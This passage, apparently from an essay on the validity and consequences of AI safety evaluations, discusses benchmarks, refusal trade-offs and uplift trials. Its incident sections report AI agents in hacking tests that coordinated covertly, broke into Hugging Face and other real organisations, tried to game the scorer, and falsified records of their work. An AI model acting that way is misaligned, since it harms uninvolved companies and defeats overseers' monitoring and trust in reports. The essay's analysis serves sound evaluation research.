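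One of their counterexamples describes attackers well. Suppose a developer divides its safety training between fraud and malicious software, and attackers always choose whichever gets less than half of the effort (software if the split is even). Each month, the developer prepares for the previous month's attacks. It puts all its effort into fraud, the attackers switch to software, it puts all its effort into software, and they switch back. If the loss is the squared difference between the share of effort spent on fraud and the share of attacks that are fraud, it is 1 every month. An even split would lower the loss to 0.25, but the developer never tries one because it only follows last month's attacks.

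### Where safety evaluation differs from the theory

In the basic theory, a given model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before it. But attackers remember what they learned from earlier deployments, so if the developer withdraws its model after the forum post and later releases it again unchanged, people will try split requests on the first day.

The basic theory also leaves out the option of not deploying anything. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the effect of deployment therefore can't be defined in Perdomo and colleagues' framework. This is a serious gap for safety, where the main question is often whether to release a model at all. To answer it, a developer has to compare the world after the release with the world without it, which includes whatever its rivals would have released.

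The convergence result depends on small changes in a model having limited effects on the data. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction uses such smoothness assumptions instead of describing what people want. These assumptions may be reasonable for thousands of borrowers who each adjust a little, but they are less reasonable for attackers, since a single discovery can lead most of them to the same weakness within a week.

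Retraining also requires observed outcomes. A bank sees thousands of defaults and can tolerate somewhat inaccurate predictions for a few rounds, but a developer worried about a deadly epidemic can't wait for several epidemics to see whether its estimates converge.

Even a perfectly stable prediction can be harmful. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict whether a patient will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the predicted risk is high, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction will look correct. The readmission model has the opposite problem, because extra care prevents the readmission and makes the warning look like a false alarm. A safety evaluation can also look wrong because the developer acted on it. If a test finds that a model could help with cyberattacks, and the developer adds filters that work, a year without attacks that used the model isn't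 evidence that the test was wrong.

The theory applies more directly when a model influences the data for its own later training. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) study language-model systems that help generate or select the examples they learn from next. Errors in one round affect the next round's data, so uncertainty accumulates. They found that confidence regions based only on the latest round's data could miss the stable point much more often than their stated confidence level implies.

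Suppose each round adds a new random error of the same typical size and passes on 90% of the accumulated error. After many rounds, the standard error is √(1 / (1 − 0.9²)) ≈ 2.3 times the standard error calculated from the latest data alone. A 95% interval based on those data alone would contain the stable value about 61% of the time. If each round passed on 50% of the error, the interval would be nearly right. An evaluator testing the tenth version of such a system therefore needs to know how much that version learned from the previous nine.

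### A fairness measure that fails after deployment

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that a model can stop meeting a fairness measure even if the people it is applied to stay the same. In one simulation, a model predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners. High-income applicants make up 80% of one group and 60% of the other. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners, and a loan multiplies the odds by ten. Before the model is deployed, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants in each group.

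The model predicts that low-income applicants won't become homeowners. On these figures, the prediction is correct for about 55% of them in each group, so the model treats the groups equally by this measure. Suppose lenders then use its predictions to find people who need help, and approve 60% of the low-income applicants in the poorer group. About 61% of the low-income applicants in that group now become homeowners, and the prediction is correct for only 39%. It is still correct for 55% in the other group, so the model no longer treats the groups equally by this measure.

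More people in the poorer group own homes, which may be what the lenders wanted. The fairness measure got worse because the model's predictions helped people, so failing such a measure isn't always a sign of harm. Mishler and Dalmasso's result concerns models that inform decisions about people, but it is also a reason for caution when judging a safety test by later outcomes, because the score may get worse while people's lives get better, or the reverse.

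One of the measures, demographic parity, still holds after deployment. It requires only that a model make each prediction equally often for both groups, so a change in outcomes can't affect it. A refusal benchmark doesn't measure outcomes either, so the model's compliance rate on the 1,000 requests will stay at about 2% whatever happens to the people who use it.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend measuring fairness against what would have happened without the decision, in this case without the loan. That quantity doesn't change when lenders approve more people. A safety evaluator could similarly ask how much harm a model would do without its filters. But nobody can observe what a borrower would have done without the loan she received, so researchers have to estimate it from other borrowers and assume that their data include every relevant difference between the borrowers.

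### Renewing the benchmark

The obvious remedy for an outdated benchmark is to keep updating its contents. In a dynamic benchmark, people look for cases where the current model fails, add them to the collection, and use the expanded collection to build the next model. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) works out how much progress this process can guarantee.

The analysis makes the generous assumptions that people find every kind of case on which a model fails and that developers can always train a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current collection. After three rounds, a majority vote among the three models has an error rate on the order of ε², provided that the initial collection resembles the cases of interest. With ε at 5%, that is about 0.25%, ignoring constant factors. Further rounds may not help. In the worst case, the error never falls below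 ε²/8, or about 0.03%, because later models can fail on cases that earlier ones handled correctly.

This worst case also appeared in simulations. Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on a set of photographs and 50 times on a set of sentence pairs. The average error levelled off above zero, even though they had chosen cases where a perfect score was possible. A more elaborate design, with three linked sequences of three rounds each, guarantees an error on the order of ε³, but it requires people to search for failures nine times.

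Disagreement about the right answers makes the problem worse. If the share of cases with random labels exceeds ε, a dynamic benchmark can fill up with them, because every model keeps getting them wrong. In a safety test, these might be questions about picking locks, which some experts call harmful and others don't. Each new version would contain more such questions, and developers would spend their effort on cases with no agreed answer.

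The theory is also about improving models, while a regulator may only want to measure one. Suppose testers replace 500 of the 1,000 requests with ones on which the model has just failed. Its compliance rate on the new test will be about 51%, although the model has not changed. If its successor gets 30%, nobody can tell from the two scores whether the successor would meet the old 3% mark. Testers can solve this by keeping a random sample of ordinary requests alongside the difficult ones and reporting the results separately.

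Shirali and colleagues also judge success on a fixed population of cases. In the refusal example, the population changes, so a model that has learned from every past failure can still face a new kind of attack.

### Drawing tests from real traffic

A developer can keep up with changes in use by sampling what people ask. It could take 10,000 recent conversations each month, have people classify them and work out the current share of split requests. OpenAI has some of the means to do this, since it now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external deployments. But monitoring produces warnings and records, and to use these as a test, someone still has to turn them into a representative sample and estimate how many failures the monitors missed.

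Random sampling works badly for rare dangers. If one conversation in a million concerns a biological weapon, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including any. The developer can add more of the conversations that its monitors flag and give them less weight in the average, but the result then depends on whether the monitors flag the right ones. Real traffic also can't include attacks that nobody has tried. OpenAI's framework similarly states that some risks may call for strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

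The traffic also depends on how the model has treated people in the past. Fybish and Susnjak describe a feedback loop in which a bank records repayments only for the loans it approved, so its later models are trained without repayment data on the people it turned away. They also describe groups that shrink with each round of data until they disappear. Suppose a model often refuses harmless questions in a regional dialect. Its speakers switch to something else, and a year later the sample contains hardly any of their questions. The measured rate of wrongful refusals falls because the people who were wrongly refused have left.

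Traffic is therefore better for updating the weights in a test than for replacing it. The developer can keep hand-written requests for rare and untried attacks, use traffic to estimate how common each ordinary kind of request has become, and ask former users why they left.

### Putting an expiry date on a safety claim

A developer could also limit how long anyone may rely on a result. It might claim that the model's compliance rate on harmful requests will stay below 3% for six months, rather than that the model "resists misuse". After six months, it would have to test the model again or restrict it.

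An expiry date alone is a crude limit on a claim. If the share of split requests starts at 5% and doubles every month, the compliance rate passes 3% after about five weeks. If the share grows by one percentage point a month, the rate passes 3% after five and a half months. In both cases, a six-month claim would be wrong before it expired. The developer would do better to add the conditions the claim depends on, for instance that split requests make up less than 10% of harmful requests, that the model and its filters stay the same, and that nobody has published a new way around them. The claim would lapse as soon as one of these conditions failed. For a claim about marginal uplift, the developer would also need to name the other tools used for comparison, and the claim would lapse when a stronger tool appeared.

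OpenAI's current process requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to the public. Each review can account for the new users and tools at that stage. A model's risk can also change while the model stays at the same stage, and an expiry date would cover that.

A model may still be available after the safety claim about it has expired. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it or strengthen its filters, but a company that has published the parameters for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Before such a release, evaluators therefore have to consider a longer period, including attacks and tools that may appear years later.

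### External validity or consequences?

A defender of the procedural view can describe all of this as a question of external validity: whether a result holds for other people, places and times. The 2% figure was accurate for the requests people sent in the first month, and the mistake was to assume it would hold for later ones. Messick also asked whether a score generalises to other occasions, and one can ask that without counting social consequences as part of validity.

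She could add that the cause of a shift does not affect the score's accuracy. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish shifts caused by a model's deployment from those with outside causes, such as an ageing population. Attackers may have learned to split requests by practising on this model or on a rival's. The compliance rate is 10.5% either way, and the same new test would reveal it.

The cause of the shift matters to anyone predicting the risk before release. A shift caused by outside events will happen whether or not the developer releases the model. But if the release causes the shift, the developer can't predict the risk without predicting how people will respond to the release. When the decision to release depends on the score, that response is partly an effect of using the test. An evaluator who claims that a model with a rate of 2% will do little harm after release is therefore making a claim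 about the effects of acting on her own result.

That is the strongest argument here for the consequential view. But as with tailoring, the evaluator only has to consider the effects that are relevant to her claim, not decide whether they are good.

Fybish and Susnjak, drawing on the philosopher Khosrowi, describe a related dispute about performativity. On what he calls the appraisal view, people may welcome a prediction's effects if they are good. On the mitigation view, modellers should anticipate those effects and correct for them. Khosrowi rejects both, because the first may let values undermine a model's credibility and the second may lose the good that a prediction could do. De Unánue and Sobrino are close to the appraisal view, since they would judge a model by whether it produces the effects an institution wants. An evaluator who corrects the 2% for the attackers she expects to arrive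 does what the mitigation view recommends, and Cizek could accept her correction as part of establishing what the score means.

Marginal uplift is harder to fit into either view. The 8-point and 1-point figures can both be accurate, and further testing won't determine which one a release rule should use. A company deciding alone may reasonably focus on the 1 point, because that is what its own withdrawal would change. A government that can restrict every developer at once has more reason to focus on the 8 points, because it could prevent the whole increase.

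## Harms and benefits that evaluations have caused

In 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of real organisations, so several safety tests caused harm before anyone had acted on their scores. Other tests have caused harm more gradually, because developers trained models to score well on them. Test results have also led companies to hold models back, which may have prevented harm.

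### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

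OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took control of an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and later of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

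Much of what went wrong concerned the safety of the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this activity was, and testing resumed. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These failures don't show that ExploitGym measures hacking ability badly.

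ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, a problem Messick called irrelevant difficulty. If 30% of the tasks are impossible, a model that can do all the others will score only 70%, and a reader who doesn't know that some tasks are impossible will underestimate the model's ability.

The same fault contributed to the break-in. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. METR concluded that agents with impossible tasks had searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the shared message board.

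Messick held that harm counts against validity only if it stems from a flaw in the measurement. This case partly meets that condition. The impossible tasks made the score less accurate and helped cause the harm, but they didn't cause it alone, since the same tasks in a properly sealed environment would have produced a misleading score without harming anyone. Messick was also writing about the effects of interpreting and using scores, and nobody had yet used these scores. Counting the break-in as a relevant harm requires a wider definition, such as that of Wallach and colleagues, which includes the effects of the measurement process.

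Cizek separates what a score means from whether to use it, which makes it clearer who is responsible for what. The benchmark's creators would have to remove the impossible tasks so that the score means what they say it does. OpenAI would have to show that the test was worth running despite the risk to outsiders, and that it had contained that risk.

### What the agents were looking for

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR later had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. The model classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand the program that would score them, and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most showed both interests, with 97 showing some interest in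 the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. OpenAI's account, published on the same day as METR's, still names the search for solutions as a primary driver of the incident.

METR's classification is uncertain. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no time to check the classification of motives closely.

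The agents' interest in the scorer is odd because they could already have passed. Within hours of setting up the message board, some had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without exploiting the target programs. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would reject flags obtained this way. They broke into another company to get around this rule, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't enforce, and their scores did not improve.

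The scorer couldn't distinguish a flag obtained by attacking the target from one the agent had calculated. If agents had submitted calculated flags for the 198 unsolved tasks, the model's score could have risen by 198 / 898, or 22 percentage points, without any improvement in its ability to do the tasks as intended. Testers can look for this kind of cheating in the transcripts, but METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained at least one falsified record of what an agent had done. The falsifications it found were small trials, but if agents learn to falsify records well, testers will lose the evidence they need to correct a score.

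The break-in also revealed abilities that the score would not have measured. An agent that failed its assigned task would get no credit, even if it had spent the time helping to break into a real company. ExploitGym was meant to test agents one at a time, and METR thinks the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Anyone who inferred from a low score that these models posed little threat to a company like Hugging Face would have been wrong. Messick would call this construct underrepresentation, and Cizek could accept the break-in as evidence about what the score means, as he did with the failure rates that exposed a fault in the golf-ball packers' test.

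However, the damage the agents did added nothing to the evidence of their ability. Testers would have learned just as much if the agents had broken into an exact copy of Hugging Face's systems that contained no real data.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same company, whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials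 from it to get further into the company's network. In the sixth run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environments. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By contrast, CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on that company's technical findings, says OpenAI called its own break-in a failure of alignment as much as of security.

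Anthropic's tests may have measured hacking ability fairly accurately. The six runs are about 1 in every 23,500 runs, so scoring them differently would barely change an average. The harm came from an open network connection. It would meet Messick's condition only if the connection had also distorted the scores, for example by letting models look up solutions in many other runs.

The tests are poorer evidence about whether a model would knowingly attack a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by this pattern but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. All three models had received false information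 about where they were, so their behaviour partly reflects how much they trusted their instructions. A model that attacks a real company under these conditions might refuse if testers told it the truth.

Both companies had removed some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, which is good practice in a dangerous-capability test. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. With these in place, the tests would have been much safer for Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have learned less about what its models can do without them.

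Safety and accuracy can therefore conflict when designing a test. Asking Cizek's two questions keeps a developer from assuming that a more accurate test is automatically a better one to run. The developer can still remove the safeguards, but it then has to spend more on isolation and monitoring. Anthropic likewise concludes that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system in which its models run.

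### Toxicity scores and dialect

Automated toxicity scoring has a longer history of harm. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the people who had labelled the training data. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect.

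Two years later, Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind showed how such a bias could reach the users of a language model. They reduced models' toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that a model has to complete, but the models got worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Human raters also often disagreed with the classifier when it still gave the altered models' responses high toxicity scores. The experiment shows that a developer can make its model worse for some people by trying to improve its toxicity score, though it did not count people harmed.

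*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes RealToxicityPrompts as an accepted standard despite the known biases of Perspective API, the classifier that scores it. Perspective API is due to shut down soon. The paper makes a conceptual argument without new measurements of dialect bias, so it can't show how large the effect is in current systems. Sap and colleagues' figure describes classifiers from 2019 and may be too high or too low for newer ones.

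Messick's condition is met here, because a speaker's dialect has nothing to do with how toxic a remark is. Cizek would agree, since he counts comparisons between groups as evidence about what a score means. Both would tell the developer to have speakers of the dialect rate a sample of the responses and then correct or replace the classifier. They might disagree about who should have looked for the problem. Messick expected validators to investigate unequal effects, while someone who follows Cizek could find the bias by comparing scores before anyone used them.

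### Refusing harmless questions

A refusal test that contains only harmful requests gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions to expose this problem, many with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of these safe questions. In 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that more recent models still show a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

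If most alarming-sounding questions are harmless, a model that complies with slightly fewer harmful ones may wrongly refuse many more harmless ones. Suppose two models each receive 100,000 such questions, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first model complies with 2% of the harmful questions and refuses 5% of the harmless ones. The second complies with 1% and refuses 40%.

| | First model | Second model |
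|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions it answers | 20 | 10 |
| Harmless questions it refuses | 4,950 | 39,600 |

The second model looks twice as safe on the refusal test. It gives 10 fewer harmful answers but wrongly refuses 34,650 more requests, each of which might come from a nurse or a programmer. This might be worthwhile if the 10 answers could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if they were insults.

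The trade-off doesn't prove that refusal tests caused the wrongful refusals. Developers who feared lawsuits or bad publicity might have made their models stricter even without a benchmark. Stronger evidence would be a developer's record that it kept a training change because the change improved the model's refusal score.

Whether Messick's condition is met depends on what the developer says the score means. If the developer calls it a measure of safe judgement, the test leaves out part of the construct, because good judgement includes answering harmless questions, and the model's refusals to nurses count against the test's validity. If the developer claims only that the model refuses certain harmful requests, the score can be accurate, and the refusals to nurses are a reason not to use it alone to decide how strict a model should be. Cizek wants this separation between what a score means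 and how it is used, but it helps nurses only if the developer also tests the model on harmless questions and acts on the result.

### Effects on smaller laboratories and the wider field

Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks also harm people who never use the tested models. They apply the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression and find four of its five forms in AI benchmarking. The first is exploitation, in which researchers everywhere work to raise scores on shared tests, but large companies are best placed to profit from the gains. Benchmarking also causes marginalisation by excluding laboratories that can't afford to compete and drawing attention away from work on less widely used languages. It creates powerlessness among researchers and users, who have to accept standards they can't change. The fourth form is cultural imperialism, which involves treating one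 group's idea of what is toxic or worth knowing as a neutral standard.

Branford and Kraft take their evidence from earlier work. In a study of 20 question-answering datasets, Kraft and two colleagues found that several over-represented men and Western locations, and that elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. Branford and Kraft also cite FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that OpenAI secretly helped to fund. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its new model on the problems, and the arrangement became public when the company released its results. Their other example is Meta's Llama 4, whose results "were fudged a little bit", according to Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist.

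These examples, and Singh and colleagues' findings about private testing on Chatbot Arena, support the claims that some benchmarks are biased and that large companies can get unfair advantages. But they don't show how much money, staff or influence smaller laboratories lose because of benchmarks. Smaller laboratories would have less computing power than their rivals even if nobody published a score.

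Branford and Kraft also claim that biased benchmarks lead to biased models. They argue that data is expensive, so a developer has little reason to buy texts about, say, Asian history if the leading benchmarks have few questions about it. This is plausible, and researchers could check it by adding such questions to a popular benchmark and seeing whether developers change the data they collect.

The claim that these effects amount to oppression is a moral one that more data wouldn't settle. Branford and Kraft call the situation an avoidable structural injustice, the political theorist Maeve McKeown's term for an unjust arrangement that powerful people or institutions could change but don't. They don't accuse most researchers of bad intentions. Someone could accept all their evidence about the datasets and still think "oppression" is too strong a word for a skilled researcher's difficulty in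 getting noticed.

They respond to the objection that anyone can publish a benchmark by arguing that very few benchmarks become standards, and that large companies are best able to exploit those that do. They also consider the objection that advanced research is expensive, and argue that the expense looks unavoidable only because the field defines progress as doing well on expensive tests.

Ulurmak and Kurban criticize many benchmarks but still call them indispensable, and they think the scores are useful evidence when readers allow for their limits. A public test may also be one of the few ways for an unknown laboratory to show that its model is better than a famous company's, because without scores customers might simply choose the famous name. Branford and Kraft themselves accept that science needs some shared standards and that the field has no better alternative yet. They want local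 evaluations, repeated over time, in which the people affected can challenge the criteria. These could be fairer to users, but a small laboratory may find it harder to pay for twenty of them than for one general benchmark.

Messick's condition covers only some of these harms. If a benchmark is meant to test knowledge of the world but most of its questions are about the West, it underrepresents its construct, and harm to users elsewhere can count against its validity. A laboratory's loss of prestige is different because the richest laboratories might still win on a perfectly representative benchmark, since they could afford to train the best models. Their advantage then wouldn't come from a measurement error.

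Cizek would treat the harm to smaller laboratories as a question about how funders, journals and customers use scores, separate from the benchmark's technical quality. Branford and Kraft disagree, arguing that nobody can assess or repair a benchmark's technical faults without considering its social setting. They are right that the setting helps to explain why some faults persist, since a company that wins on a biased test has little reason to fix it. But a researcher can still show that a dataset contains too many questions about men by counting them, whoever benefits from the result.

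### When a test result holds back a model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. The decision denied customers the model and may have protected people from harm, though nobody can identify or count those people.

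After the events of July, it was reasonable to worry about a model that exceeds its authority. If OpenAI ran the tests without the instructions and safeguards that customers would get, the model may have overstepped far more often than it would have in public use. The results could still be accurate for OpenAI's own research systems, where a similar model had already done damage.

Cizek would first ask how well the tests predict such behaviour, and only then whether the expected harm justified the delay. Messick would also have wanted evidence that using the tests brought some benefit. But as with the employers' adjusted test scores, he would not have accepted a good outcome as proof that the scores were accurate.

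A useless test can appear to do good. Suppose a developer has 100 models, of which 10 are unsafe, and tosses a coin to decide whether to release each one. On average, it blocks 50 models, including 5 unsafe ones. The developer could truthfully say that its test had kept five unsafe models from the public. If wrongly blocking a safe model counts as a loss of 1 and wrongly releasing an unsafe one as a loss of 99, the expected losses are as follows.

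| Policy | Safe models blocked | Unsafe models released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model | 0 | 10 | 990 |
| Toss a coin | 45 | 5 | 540 |
| Block every model | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The coin toss is much better than releasing every model, but only because it blocks half of them, since it contains no information about any model. Under the standard that De Unánue and Sobrino propose, which compares a system's effects with those of the previous policy, the coin would pass if the developer had previously released everything. To find out whether a test's information helps, the developer has to compare the test with blocking the same number of models at random. If a test also blocked 50 models but caught 9 of the 10 unsafe ones, the loss would be 41 for the safe models blocked plus 99 for the unsafe model released. The total of 140 is 400 less than with the coin.

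A single case like GPT-6.1 Astra can't provide this comparison. The decision to hold the model back may well have been right, since a developer that fears a very serious mistake can reasonably act on weak evidence. But it also prevented anyone from seeing how the model would have behaved in public. The best evidence about the tests would come from repeating them under more realistic conditions and checking whether models that did well on them later did only what they were authorized to do.

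The July incident also had some benefits. OpenAI delayed major training runs, began to require monitoring for more of its tests and reported a security flaw to the maker of one of the programs it used. OpenAI's disclosure of the incident led Anthropic to find three intrusions that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. These benefits came from investigating how the tests had gone wrong, so they don't show that ExploitGym's scores were valid. AI developers received most of the benefits, while Hugging Face and the other victims had never agreed to take part. The agents exposed two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, but a test that the company had agreed to could have revealed them with much less harm.

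## How the consequences of an evaluation can be studied

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost the chance to see how the model would have behaved in public. Studying whether a safety test does more good than harm involves the same difficulty. The effect of using a test is the difference between what happens when people base decisions on it and what would have happened if they had used another test or none, but only one of these outcomes can be observed.

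### The decisions that a test changes

Let Y(T) be the total harm over a year if developers decide on releases by test T, and Y(0) the total if they decide without it. The effect of using the test on harm is

Y(T) − Y(0)

A negative result means the test reduces harm. Comparing two tests would require replacing Y(0) with the harm under the second test and doing the same calculation for benefits.

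Suppose developers have 40 models to decide on. They would release 36 of them without the refusal test and 30 with it.

| Decision without the test | Decision with the test | Models | Serious incidents if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 29 | 58 |
| Release | Block | 7 | 35 |
| Block | Release | 1 | 2 |
| Block | Block | 3 | 9 |

With the test, the released models cause 58 + 2 = 60 incidents. Without it, there would have been 58 + 35 = 93, so the test prevents 33. But if the seven models that the test blocked were harmless, there would have been only 58 incidents without it, so the test adds two and denies people seven useful models. The public sees 60 incidents in both cases, so we can't tell from harm after release whether the test helped. Nearly all of that harm comes from models that developers would have released anyway.

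The test may still affect those 29 models. A developer might leave out a filter because of a good score, or train the model to refuse nurses. The comparison has to cover everything developers do differently because the test exists.

A release committee could find out with little effort which decisions a test changes by recording a provisional decision before it sees the score. If the committee changes its decision in only 2 of 50 cases, the test can't be having much effect, good or bad, through release decisions. The record may be unreliable, because a committee that knows a score is coming may not think hard about its provisional decision. It also wouldn't show what the blocked models would have done if released.

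A randomised trial could measure how an evaluation's scores affect outcomes. Suppose an organisation that scores medical chatbots sends its scores to 100 of 200 hospitals, chosen at random, and later compares how many patients came to harm in each group. All the hospitals can buy the same chatbots, so a difference too large to be due to chance would be an effect of giving them the scores.

Too few developers build the most advanced models for a randomized comparison of those that use a test and those that don't to work well. If three of six developers were randomly assigned to use the test, there would be 20 possible ways to choose the three. Even if the test were useless, the three that used it would have the three best records afterwards 1 time in 20. The developers might also copy each other's safeguards, which would hide a real effect.

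Researchers could also compare models just above and just below a pass mark. Models with compliance rates of 2.9% and 3.1% are nearly alike, but if the pass mark is 3%, only the second gets extra safeguards. The comparison would show what the safeguards achieve for models near the mark, unless developers had kept trying versions until one scored 2.9%.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Human uplift studies instead randomise who gets to use a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the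 internet but no language models.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them objectives but no protocols, and had them choose reagents from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

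The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference. The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

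So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they found, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. It suggests that access to models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and more than a doubling of the chance of success.

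*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported a much larger figure for tests on computers, where novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the laboratory setting may not explain the whole gap. But Hong and colleagues found several reasons why written tests might overstate how much a model helps a beginner. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice may not notice such errors. Both groups in their study also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching.

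The trial is evidence about what benchmark scores mean. If a model beats experts on written questions about virology but hardly helps novices in a laboratory, a high score doesn't support the claim that the model gives novices dangerous skills. Messick would count such a result as evidence on the external aspect of validity, and Cizek could accept it as evidence about the score's meaning.

The trial helps estimate one of the quantities needed to study the effect of using a benchmark to decide on releases. It doesn't measure that effect itself, because access to the models was assigned at random and no developer released or withheld anything because of a score. Suppose a high benchmark score leads a developer to add filters that make its model useless for a task that 5% of novices can do without it. If the model would have made success 1.42 times as likely, the filters prevent about 2 successes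 per 100 people who try, with an interval from 0 to 8. A developer who relied on the figure of 4.16 from the computer tests would expect them to prevent 16. To work out the effect of using the benchmark, the developer would also have to know how many people would try, what they would do if they succeeded, and how much legitimate research the filters would obstruct.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which made the work easier than it would be for a criminal. But 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and more skilled users might have got more help from them. The models are also over a year old. A developer therefore couldn't cite the trial as proof that a model released in late 2026 needs no safeguards.

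### Watching people use a system

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's first-order effects, its immediate outputs, from its second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using it. Benchmarks measure first-order effects. To study second-order effects, the paper recommends more red teaming and field tests, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system repeatedly over days or weeks under partly controlled conditions. Researchers would randomly assign people to conditions and study both what they do and what the system answers.

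A field test could measure one effect of the refusal test directly. Suppose training a model to pass the test lowers its compliance rate from 6% to 2%. Researchers could give some nurses the original model and others the retrained one, and count how often each group has to look up a dose elsewhere. Any difference would show the effect of the retraining. To attribute it to the use of the test, researchers would also need to know that the developer retrained the model only because of the test.

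Schwartz and colleagues want hubs where universities, companies and civil society would run such studies. Organisations would bring their questions, members of the public would take part, and independent testers would add credibility. They acknowledge that no such infrastructure exists yet and that the work is slower and more expensive than benchmarking. They also suggest that evaluators and people with a stake in the result estimate what might happen "without the evaluation effort". That comes close to Y(0), but the paper doesn't develop the idea and mostly concerns the effects of AI systems rather than of evaluations.

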